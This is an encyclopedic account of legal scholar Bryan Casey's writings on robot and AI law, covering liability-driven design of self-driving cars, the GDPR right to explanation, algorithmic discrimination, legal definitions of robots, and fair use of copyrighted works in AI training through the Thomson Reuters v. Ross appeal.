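# Bryan Casey: career and writings on the law of robots and AI

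## Legal training, posts at Stanford and first articles, 2016 to 2018

Bryan Casey is an American legal scholar who has written about robots, self-driving cars and machine learning, mostly at Stanford University and mostly between 2016 and 2021. The articles cover what the law can do when a machine injures someone, treats people unfairly or learns from work that belongs to somebody else. They use "robot" to mean any hardware or software that behaves intelligently, including programs as well as cars.

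Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017) has found readers outside law schools. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix lists it among dozens of articles that brought a thought experiment from moral philosophy into the debate on self-driving cars. *Wired* also covered the article, as Bay told colleagues at Stanford in *Bryan Casey Gets Published* (2017). Casey's position in the debate was unusual because his main claim was that the philosophers had picked the wrong topic.

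### Posts at Stanford

Casey was still studying for a JD (the American professional law degree) in Stanford Law School's class of 2018 when the *Northwestern University Law Review* published *Amoral Machines* in August 2017. Casey was also a fellow of CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, which works on computing and law. According to a conference biography from this period, Stanford Law School's *Bryan Casey*, Casey's latest research focused on the role of profit and liability in the design of high-stakes decision-making algorithms.

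By 2019 Casey was teaching at the law school as a lecturer and held a fellowship at the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford (CARS), where engineers and other scholars study cars and automated driving, according to the author note to *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), an article on proving fault after robot accidents. In March 2021, when the *Texas Law Review* published Lemley and Casey (2021), an article on copyright, Casey listed only the CARS fellowship.

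Mark Lemley, who co-wrote that article, is a Stanford law professor and, according to ProMarket's *Mark A. Lemley*, the most-cited scholar of intellectual property law in the world. Stanford Law School's *Mark A. Lemley* (2026) lists remedies and the law of AI among his courses. He and Casey were working together by April 2018, when Stanford hosted We Robot, an annual conference on robot law and policy. Lemley co-chaired it and, according to the column *Deception* (2018), repeatedly asked the participants why robots are different. The agenda, Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018* (2018), lists Lemley and Casey on 13 April with "Remedies for Robots", a paper on what courts can order after a robot does harm. It also lists Casey in a smaller session on self-driving cars and litigation the day before. "Remedies for Robots" became a Stanford working paper that July and a *University of Chicago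 Law Review* article in 2019.

### Terms from accident law

Casey's arguments use a few legal terms that a car accident can illustrate. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing and breaks her leg. Her claim belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue. Usually she will sue the driver for negligence, which requires her to show that the driver failed to take reasonable care, for instance by looking at a phone while driving. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were.

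If a car fails to stop because its maker chose brakes too weak for its weight, a claimant can sue the maker for a design defect. American lawyers commonly classify such claims as "strict" products liability. Casey considers the label a misnomer because the claimant still has to show that something was wrong with the design, which amounts to showing fault.

If she wins, the court grants a remedy, normally damages, which are money for medical bills, lost wages and damaged property. The court may also issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. For example, it could order the maker to stop selling the car. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks a penalty for contempt of court.

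### Two articles on disability law

The first two articles concern Uber, the ride-hailing company, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the federal law against disability discrimination. Uber had resisted claims under the Act by describing itself as a software platform and not a transport service. In *Uber's Dilemma* (2017) Casey asked what would follow if it lost. A court that held Uber to a transport provider's duties might force it to control its drivers more closely, and the more a company controls its workers, the weaker its case for treating them as independent contractors. Uber's drivers were already suing for employee status in *O'Connor v. Uber Technologies*. A few little-noticed disability cases could therefore cost Uber hundreds of millions of dollars or more and unsettle the many startups with the same business model. The weak point in this argument is that it depends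 on a ruling that requires more control over drivers. If Uber could comply in some other way, the ruling would not change their status.

The other article, *A Loophole Large Enough to Drive an Autonomous Vehicle Through*, came out in December 2016 and concerns the words "new van" in the Act. Taxis are exempt from the Act's wheelchair-access requirements unless they are new vans with fewer than eight seats, so taxi companies bought used vans. Buses have no such exemption, and 99.8 per cent of public transport buses now take wheelchairs, while very few taxis do. Uber planned to put about a hundred new Volvo SUVs, with self-driving equipment added, on the road in Pittsburgh. Because these vehicles were new, the exemption depended on whether they were vans, a term the Act never defines. The same question arose in New York City after it chose a new Nissan minivan as its standard taxi in 2011.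 Disability campaigners sued, and the two sides could not even agree on how to measure the hood, which mattered because one federal definition of a van allows at most 30 inches of bodywork ahead of the windshield. The campaigners' expert measured 29.3 inches. The city settled and promised to make half its taxis accessible by 2020, so no court ever answered the question.

### *Amoral Machines*

In *Amoral Machines*, Casey expects carmakers to obey the law as cheaply as they can when making decisions about life and death, just as a taxi company does when it buys used vans to avoid a rule about new ones.

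The article starts from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. About 90 per cent of survey respondents say they would pull the switch. In one study, when the lone worker was the respondent's romantic partner, only about a quarter said they would. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 68 per cent would switch, 8 per cent would not, and the rest took neither position.

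Self-driving cars made the puzzle practical. A car moving too fast to stop may have to either hit a child who has run into the road or swerve and injure its passenger, and its engineers have to decide in advance what it will do. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had urged engineers to build explicit ethical reasoning into robots, and a field called machine ethics developed around that aim.

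Casey objects that the law already governs these cases. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that to see what the law is, one should look at it like a "bad man" who has no interest in ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Casey puts the profit-seeking company in this man's place. The company knows that courts award damages after accidents, so it changes its designs beforehand to make those awards smaller. It has no such reason to prevent harm that nobody can make it pay for.

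The argument rests on two imagined cases. In the first, five teenagers chase a ball into the street in front of a self-driving car, which can either hit them or swerve and overturn with its passenger inside. The company is strictly liable, so it must pay either five victims or one, and the car should swerve to limit the payout. The second case is morally identical but happens in a place that recognises contributory negligence, a defence that defeats a claim if the victim's own carelessness helped to cause the accident. Because the teenagers were careless, the company would owe them nothing but would have to pay an injured passenger, so the car should keep going.

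Real cars have to work with probabilities. Casey quotes the engineering researcher Noah Goodall, who describes systems that multiply the size of each possible outcome by its likelihood and add up the results. This resembles the Hand formula, a legal test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L). Hand's L is the loss to society, but a company that maximises profit will count only the part it expects to pay.

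An example with invented figures shows the difference. A careless cyclist veers in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane, with a 60 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist, or swerve, with a 20 per cent chance of hitting another car whose occupants have done nothing wrong. Damages would be $500,000 for the cyclist and $1,000,000 for the occupants, whom the company must compensate under either rule.

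| Crash response | Probability × damages | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Company's expected cost if the cyclist's carelessness defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.6 × $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Swerve | 0.2 × $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A company that looks only at expected payouts will make the car swerve under the first rule and brake under the second, even though the injuries and their probabilities are the same in both columns. Casey draws the hopeful conclusion that citizens who dislike what the cars do can change the liability rules through ordinary politics, and that the companies will then redesign the cars out of self-interest.

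The result would be less stark in most American states, which have replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence. Under that rule, a careless victim's damages are reduced in proportion to the victim's share of the blame. If the cyclist were 40 per cent to blame, braking would cost the company $180,000, only $20,000 less than swerving. At 30 per cent, the company would prefer to swerve.

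### How far the argument holds

Casey offers little direct evidence that companies already design cars in this way. His main example is Tesla's Autopilot, whose speed closely follows the posted limit. Casey observes that nobody expected Tesla to work out the morally correct speed for each road, although every extra mile per hour shifts risk onto other people. However, the news report behind the example concerned a December 2016 update that held Autopilot to the limit on undivided roads. Chris Gerdes, co-director of CARS, said in Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the industry does not fully accept that automated cars should follow the law. Some people in it want the cars to speed when human drivers do. This does not refute Casey, because a company that minimises liability might also let its cars speed if it expected few penalties. But it means the theory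 predicts very little until someone has estimated the costs.

One of those costs is the damages that courts award to a victim. Damages include lost wages, so injuring a poorly paid person costs less. If low earnings cut the cyclist's damages from $500,000 to $300,000, braking costs $180,000 and becomes the cheaper choice even under strict liability, though the injury is just as severe. Casey was aware of the problem. Darling, in *Autonomous Vehicles and The Law*, reported on a CodeX conference session at which Casey spoke in 2018. One point made at the session was that cars which minimise payouts might drive more slowly in rich neighbourhoods, or choose to hit an old car instead of a BMW. This problem does not undermine the prediction about companies, but it weakens the hopeful conclusion, because making companies pay for every accident would not be enough to make their cars behave well.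 Legislators would also have to change how courts value people.

Unsettled law is a harder problem for the prediction. Casey deals with it in a footnote, treating it as a marginal complication along with insurance, administrative costs and regulatory uncertainty. Two years later, in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey drew a distinction that gives the point more weight, between calculable risk, which companies can predict and price, and legal uncertainty, which they cannot. If no court has decided whether the careless cyclist can recover damages, braking is cheaper as long as the company puts the chance of having to pay in full below two-thirds. Two companies with different lawyers could therefore build cars that do opposite things. This is most likely in new kinds of accident, which are the ones people want an answer for.

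Gerdes, who worked on the question with Ford, also looks to the law but does not forecast payouts. Every driver owes other road users a duty of care, so under his approach the car does all it physically can to avoid the person who created the danger, without drawing anyone else into the collision. It would brake for the cyclist and never swerve into the other car, whatever the figures in the table. Gerdes adds that a maker whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. If that is right, Casey was correct that law can settle the design, but it would do so through a duty that engineers build into the car. Translating legal duties into code is difficult because, as *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out, applying rules generally takes some common sense, and computers interpret them literally.

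Reputation also affects what companies do, as Casey's opening anecdote shows. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's future cars would save their occupants even at the cost of pedestrians' lives. Within days Mercedes said he had been misquoted. The company was responding to bad press, with no court involved. In a footnote, Casey allows for media backlash and consumer psychology, but replies that robots that take them into account will be more nuanced and no more ethical. With that reply he can still claim that companies follow profit, but not the narrower claim that they follow liability. If hitting a cyclist cost the company $400,000 in lost sales and swerving cost it none, braking would have an expected cost of $240,000 even if the cyclist had no legal claim, and the company would have the car swerve. Customers' moral opinions would then shape the design, and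 the public argument over ethics that Casey wanted to set aside would help form those opinions.

Like Casey, Stephen Zoepf, then executive director of CARS, had lost patience with the trolley problem. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, he called agonising over it "not productive" and thought it more important to ask how much risk society will accept from these cars. LaCroix objects on philosophical grounds to the way researchers have used survey answers to trolley cases as a benchmark for ethical software, because such answers show what people prefer on average rather than what is right.

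Defenders of machine ethics reply that the law alone is not enough. Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Casey criticises, argued in an essay on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society that a car which slavishly followed the law might be dangerous. Because the legal framework for such cars did not yet exist, Lin wanted ethics to inform it from the start. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the thought experiments. The ideal gas law explains much about real gases even though no real gas is ideal, and an artificial case can similarly isolate a morally important feature, such as the difference between killing someone and letting someone die. Keeling accepts that real collisions involve risk, but argues that nobody can calculate an expected value without first deciding what is valuable.

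Casey and Keeling are partly answering different questions, since Casey predicts what companies will do and Keeling asks what their cars ought to do. In his conclusion, though, Casey wants citizens to rewrite liability law until even an amoral company has reason to build a car that behaves ethically. To do that, they need some answer to Keeling's question, which Holmes's "bad man" theory of law doesn't provide.

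## Explaining algorithms, discrimination and the definition of a robot, 2018 to 2020

Unlike people hit by a self-driving car, who know they have been harmed, people denied a loan by a computer usually cannot tell whether it made a mistake or treats a whole group worse than others. Between 2018 and 2020, Casey published three articles on how the law should deal with such systems. The earliest began as a working paper on European law, *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate* (Casey, 2018). Ashkon Farhangi, a product manager at Google, and Roland Vogl, the executive director of CodeX, then joined as co-authors. The final version, *Rethinking Explainable Machines* (Casey, Farhangi and Vogl, 2019), appeared in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

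### What European law says about automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such decisions if the person consents or a contract makes it necessary, but it must then let the person ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 require the company to tell people that it makes automated decisions about them, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.

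None of these articles uses the word "explanation". The word appears in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which lists a right to an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. A recital can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but it cannot create a rule by itself. So if a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank must say something about how the software works. Scholars disputed whether it must also say why the software refused that particular applicant.

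Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument with a conference paper in 2016. They pointed out that the most powerful machine-learning models do not follow rules that a person can read, and suggested that a company might comply by answering basic questions, such as which features of an application count most. Sandra Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, only a "right to be informed". Selbst and Powles (2017) answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, whatever it is called. In their view, the information must at least enable people to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

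Casey sided with Selbst and Powles on the text. He complained that Wachter and colleagues had passed over the word "meaningful" and had ended up accepting much of what their title denied. But he thought everyone in the debate, including Selbst and Powles, had spent too long on the wording and neglected the authorities that would enforce it.

### From explanations to audits

Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, the British data protection authority could fine a company at most £500,000, less than 0.002 per cent of Facebook's revenue in 2017. For a breach of the articles on automated decisions, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is higher, which for Facebook came to about €1.28 billion. The authorities can also demand data from a company, audit the company and ban it from processing personal data. Casey accepted that courts would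 finally decide how to interpret the GDPR, but expected companies to care most about how the authorities that could fine them interpreted it. *Amoral Machines* makes a similar assumption about carmakers.

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of the EU's national data protection authorities, had already issued guidelines interpreting the law on automated decisions in October 2017. Under the guidelines, a company could not use complexity as an excuse for telling people nothing. It should explain in simple terms what criteria it used, what data went into the decision, where the data came from and how it built any profile of the person, but it did not have to disclose the full algorithm. It could not avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The Working Party also urged companies to keep checking their data for bias, both when designing a system and while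 using it.

Casey connected this last recommendation to Article 35, which requires a "data protection impact assessment" before a company starts any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company must describe the system and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. This duty applies more widely than Article 22 because it also covers systems that advise a human who makes the final decision. Casey also noticed that a company unsure whether it needs an assessment may have to carry one out to find out.

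He predicted that such algorithmic audits (systematic checks of how a decision system works and what effects it has) would become normal practice and do more good than individual requests for explanations. He expected the practice to spread beyond Europe because many companies would find it easier to apply one standard to all customers than to run separate systems.

Audits can reveal disparities that explanations of individual decisions miss. Suppose a lender refuses 30 per cent of applicants from one district and 15 per cent from another, although incomes and repayment records in the two districts are alike. Each person refused may receive a true and sensible explanation, such as a short credit history, but the gap appears only when someone compares all the decisions. Casey also argued that people have little time to pursue explanations and little power to act on them, and that a strict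 duty to explain could keep companies from using accurate models that are hard to interpret.

Edwards and Veale, two scholars based in Britain, had already made many of these arguments. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), they argued that the law was restrictive and unclear about when anyone could claim an explanation, and that the explanations computer scientists knew how to produce might not be the kind the law required. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which an explanation looks like a remedy without being one. They saw more promise in impact assessments, certification and the rights to erase one's data or move it elsewhere. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they added that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person.

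Casey cites Edwards and Veale's prediction that assessments will become the norm, so the two sides disagree more about terminology than about what companies should do. He treats the assessments as part of a "muscular" right to explanation, while they present them as an alternative to one. Their usage is clearer, because the GDPR does not oblige a company to publish its assessment. A rejected applicant may never see it, and it is odd to call something a right to explanation if it explains nothing to the person concerned. Casey had accused Wachter and colleagues of quarrelling over labels, but he uses "right to explanation" very broadly himself.

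His evidence for audits also has a gap. He points to their record of finding discrimination in opaque systems, but researchers and journalists outside the companies did much of that work, whereas in an impact assessment the company examines itself. The comparison holds only if authorities use their powers to check the results, or if companies publish enough for outsiders to check them.

### The EU Court's ruling and the AI Act

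In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice settled the main point in the dispute. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, her credit score was good, and she took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court later found that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court enforcing that finding then asked the EU Court what the agency had to do.

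According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her only the algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or a court, which will weigh the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

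Casey was therefore correct that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and the guidelines he relied on were correct that it does not require disclosing the full algorithm. The case weakens his claim that the right's real power lay in audits, because this customer used it as an individual remedy. She also had to go through an authority, two Austrian courts and the EU Court to establish what explanation she was owed over a €10 phone contract, which is the kind of burden Edwards and Veale had in mind.

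The EU has since added a second right, in Article 86 of its AI Act. People can ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*). This applies to decisions based on systems the Act classes as high-risk, even if the system did not decide alone. Under the Act's original timetable, the right applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems.

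Douglas doubts that either right can work for complex models. When nobody can trace how a model gets from its inputs to its output, engineers use a second method to estimate which inputs mattered, and the estimate may be wrong. He would allow fully automated decisions only where the model is simple enough to follow. The kind of answer the EU Court suggested partly avoids this difficulty. The agency can add €300 to the customer's monthly income figure and run the model again to see whether the refusal would have changed, without knowing how the model works. The customer then has a reliable answer about her income, though she still cannot tell whether the model is fair to people like her.

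### *Title 2.0*

Casey took up that problem in American law in *Title 2.0* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Law & Mobility*. Studies had reported racial disparities in waiting times, cancelled rides and service availability at companies including Uber, Lyft, Grubhub and Amazon's delivery business. In a summary of the article, Casey observes that all of these studies measured discrimination statistically. A rider who waits twelve minutes has no way of knowing that riders of another race wait eight. This creates a difficulty under Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in places such as hotels and restaurants, because it remains unclear whether claimants can rely on statistics showing that a practice has a discriminatory effect. They may instead have to prove that someone meant to discriminate, and there may be no such person when an algorithm assigns the cars.

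Casey wants the law updated so that Title II remains effective against businesses run by algorithms, whether or not they are online platforms. But allowing claims based on effects would not be enough to help the rider, because Title II lists the kinds of establishment it covers and ride-hailing is not among them. She would first have to persuade a court that the statute applies to Uber.

### *You Might Be a Robot*

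Casey had already seen, in the case of Uber's vans, how much can depend on a word that a statute leaves undefined. In *You Might Be a Robot*, published in the *Cornell Law Review*, Casey and Lemley (2020) examine the problems that definitions themselves cause. They argue that there may be no right definition of a robot or of AI, because the technologies are too varied and change too fast. The article opens with an episode in which people mistook genuine tweets for fakes, and false news followed, according to an excerpt in Technology - Academics - Policy's *Mark Lemley Proposes We Embrace The Ineffable Nature of AI* (2019).

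Some of its examples are definitions that are too broad. A federal cybersecurity law from the 1980s protected "federal interest computers". Its drafters did not foresee that ordinary appliances would contain computers, and a surprising number of refrigerators now meet the definition, according to Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019). Other laws define a car's driver by where a person sits, so someone asleep in a fully automated car might count as its driver and be liable for a crash. Federal vehicle safety standards, by contrast, are too narrow. They are based on the assumption that only humans drive, so they could exclude automated cars even if those cars drove better than people.

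California's law on bots is a more debatable example. It requires automated accounts that try to influence how Californians vote or what they buy to disclose that they are bots. NewsLab notes that this duty falls on a bot's owner or creator, not on the platform. Casey and Lemley warn that the law defines a bot so broadly that a person might count as one just for owning a smartphone. The enacted wording is narrower than that suggests, since it covers only accounts where people are not behind all or nearly all of the activity. It doesn't cover someone who types their own posts on a phone. It is less clear whether it covers an account such as a shop's, where an employee writes a month of advertisements in one afternoon and software posts them.

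Drafters still run into these problems. The GUARD Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would have intelligence agencies assess the security risks of certain walking robots. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, the bill defines them as robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", so a manufacturer could escape the definition by adding two legs to a four-legged robot.

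Casey and Lemley's first piece of advice is to regulate "verbs, not nouns", which means writing rules about conduct instead of a kind of machine. Their model is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which Congress passed to stop touts from using software to buy up tickets. The Act restricts attempts to get round the security checks on ticket websites and does not try to define a ticket bot, so it applies whatever sort of program a tout uses.

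Some laws cannot avoid using a word such as "robot" or "bot". A rule that bots must identify themselves, for example, requires someone to decide which accounts are bots. For these cases the article proposes "Turing's Razor", named after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who suggested judging whether a machine is intelligent by whether people can tell its behaviour apart from a human's. In the same spirit, the law would identify robots case by case, using six functional criteria instead of a general definition. Behaviour alone will not always be enough to identify a bot. California wants to unmask bots that write exactly like people, and to recognise those a judge would also need evidence of how the account is run.

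Casey and Lemley think courts are generally better placed than legislatures to make these judgements, because a court considers a particular machine in a particular dispute, while a legislature has to define machines that nobody has built yet. Where the law needs a definition, they want regulators to write a short-lived one, because regulators can revise rules more easily than legislatures can amend statutes.

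### Knowing in advance

Deciding case by case is a problem for companies because they have to design their products before any court has ruled. The EU's AI Act shows how far a general definition can help them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after its release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition sets no minimum level of autonomy and doesn't require a system to adapt, so whether a product qualifies depends mostly on whether it "infers".

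Three hypothetical lenders score loan applicants in different ways. At the first, employees have written a table that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts five for a missed payment. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so this system is outside the definition. The second lender uses a neural network trained on past loans, which is clearly inside the definition. At the third, employees chose five factors, and a standard statistical program used past loans to work out how much weight each should have. It is hard to say whether that program "infers" anything in the Act's sense. The answer matters to the lender because the Act treats using AI to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and therefore requires testing, documentation and human oversight.

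The definition therefore gives two of the lenders an answer, which Turing's Razor could not do before the first judgments. This matters because, as Casey had argued in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, companies cannot price legal uncertainty. Insurance Journal warns that broad definitions hold back new products because developers worry about rules never meant for them. A vague standard can do the same damage, since developers who cannot tell whether a rule covers them will also worry.

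The article prefers to leave definitions to courts, with regulators as a fallback, but for the third lender the fallback looks more useful. In 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on what counts as an AI system, with examples of simple statistical methods that fall outside the definition. The Commission can revise the guidelines as technology changes, but they do not bind the courts, so a lender that relies on them still runs some risk.

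Rules about conduct can spare companies from having to classify their technology. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made by a machine alone, whether the machine uses a points table or a neural network. The line between automated and human decisions can also be blurred, for example by token human approval, which the guidelines address. But a lender can keep a decision from being fully automated by giving an employee the information and authority to overrule the score.

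## Copyright in AI training data and the later career record, 2020 to 2026

A company that trains a model on photographs, books or songs has to copy works that mostly belong to other people. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) argue that the law should usually allow this without permission or payment. They posted a draft in 2020, and the final version came out 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the systems they discuss recognise things such as road signs, faces and speech, but they also anticipated generative AI. The paper opens with MuseNet, an OpenAI program that could turn five seconds of a song into a full piece in another artist's style. The author note lists Lemley as a partner at the law firm Durie Tangri.

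### Fair use and its four factors

Copyright covers almost everything people write, photograph or record, from the moment they make it until 70 years after the author's death. It protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts or ideas, so anyone may retell the events in a history book in their own words.

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work, since fiction gets more protection than factual writing; how much of the work the user took; and the effect on the market for it. A reviewer who quotes two lines of a novel has a new purpose, takes very little and replaces no sales, so the use is fair even though the novel is fiction.

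Under the first fair use factor, courts since the 1990s have mainly asked whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose. Training copies whole works, often for profit, and changes nothing in them, so Lemley and Casey saw a real risk that courts would reject the defence. If the defence failed, a court could award up to $150,000 for each registered work, whatever the owner lost, so a company that copied a million of them could in theory owe $150 billion.

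### Learning from a stop sign

A self-driving car needs many photographs of stop signs before it can recognise one. The copyright in each photograph covers the photographer's choices, such as lighting and composition, but the car's engineers need only the fact that the picture contains a stop sign. Copyright law has never forbidden a person from getting that fact by looking, but a machine cannot look at a photograph without copying it. Lemley and Casey conclude that a copyright claim here would give the photographer control over something that belongs to the public.

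Lemley and Casey propose a rule they call "fair learning". Under this rule, if a developer copies a work to learn from its unprotected parts, courts would presume that the purpose is fair under the first fair use factor, even if the work is fiction and the developer copied all of it. Market harm would outweigh that presumption only if the use directly interferes with the copyright owner's core market.

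The rule builds on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which Accolade, a games company, had copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court held that the copying was fair use because Accolade needed it to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. Courts later allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search service. In other cases, courts rejected fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a court ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, although they wanted the data and not the prose. Lemley and Casey suggest that fair learning could cover the scientists too.

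They also argue on practical grounds that refusing fair use would not get the owners paid, because most photographs carry no information about who owns them and nobody can negotiate with millions of strangers. It would stop the training, or leave it to companies such as Google and Facebook that had already collected the data for other purposes. Gaps in the data would make the systems worse. For example, a car might miss a stop sign at night in the rain, or an airport scanner might fail to identify women of colour.

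Their main example of fairer data suggests that more varied data helps, but it doesn't show that developers need fair use to get it. IBM and the makers of MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset, gathered millions of pictures from outside their own collections, partly to reduce bias, and the press attacked them for it. The photographers had released those pictures under Creative Commons licences, which give permission for reuse in advance.

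The press coverage raised another objection, that free access to photographs helps companies build surveillance tools. Clearview AI had collected more than three billion pictures for a face-recognition database that it licensed to police. Lemley and Casey share some of this concern but think copyright is the wrong tool for it. The ownership rules support their view, because the photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph and the person pictured may have no claim.

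### Where the defence stops

Lemley and Casey do not think training is always fair use. A system that writes pop songs in the style of Taylor Swift learns from the expression itself, and its songs may compete with hers. They suggest separating the learning from the output. People learn music by singing other people's songs, so perhaps a machine should also be free to study what makes an Ariana Grande song sound like one. Using that knowledge to catch people who copy her would be uncontroversial, but if the machine produces substitutes for her songs, fair use is much harder to defend.

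Copying a competitor's whole training database is also unlikely to be fair use. Copyright can protect the selection and arrangement of a database, and unlike a single photograph, a training database gets its value from being used for training. A developer can often buy a licence from the database's one owner, and Lemley and Casey think it reasonable to expect that. If the owner refuses to deal with competitors, Lemley and Casey would consider requiring it to license the data on reasonable terms in fields such as medicine, where public safety is at stake.

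Copyright owners object that training on their works without payment deprives them of licence fees. Lemley and Casey replied that this argument is circular, because an owner has lost a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. They also pointed out that no organisation licensed individual works for training, though they accepted that one might emerge. Since then, publishers including News Corp have sold OpenAI access to their archives. Such deals weaken the claim that licensing is impractical for news or books from large publishers, but they do little to help a developer who needs holiday photographs from millions of people.

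One objection to the comparison with human learning is that people usually have to pay for their books. Lemley and Casey answer by extending the rule to people. It would protect someone who copies an entire work only to learn the facts in it, such as a scientist with a journal article or a citizen with a building code. But a student who photocopies a whole chemistry textbook also wants only the facts. Only the fourth fair use factor, market harm, could exclude the student's copying, because students are the publisher's core market. The result therefore depends largely on how courts define that market.

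### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training faced a similar problem, because the copyright owner's customers were also looking for facts, in this case about the law. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, writes headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence used them to train a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from the opinions themselves. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), Ross closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit.

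*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the 2026 appeal opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, describes how Ross trained its program. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It returned only text from existing opinions and was not generative AI.

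Ross looks like a good candidate for fair learning under the first factor because it wanted the connection between a question and the passage that answers it, and had little use for the editors' prose. Judge Stephanos Bibas nevertheless ruled against it in February 2025. He decided the first and fourth factors for Thomson Reuters and the second and third for Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. He distinguished *Sega*, reasoning that Accolade had to copy the code to reach the ideas in it, while Ross had no such need. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough for him on the fourth factor. Lemley and Casey had called this reasoning circular. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised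 the ruling's treatment of intermediate copying and the training-data market.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. The court treated the training as an intermediate step towards a rival service and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's report of 1 October 2026. Ross had compared its prices with Westlaw's in its advertising, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

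The court thus rejected the first step of *Fair Learning*. It did not matter that Ross's customers never saw a headnote, because the finished product did the same job as Westlaw. A court applying Lemley and Casey's rule could still have reached the same result through the fourth factor, since Ross was competing in Westlaw's core market. Their practical arguments would not have helped Ross either. The headnotes had a single, well-known owner, so Ross did not have to track down many copyright holders. The memo writers could also have written their own questions, but they used the headnotes because, according to the record quoted in the opinion, they were "an easy way" to frame questions.

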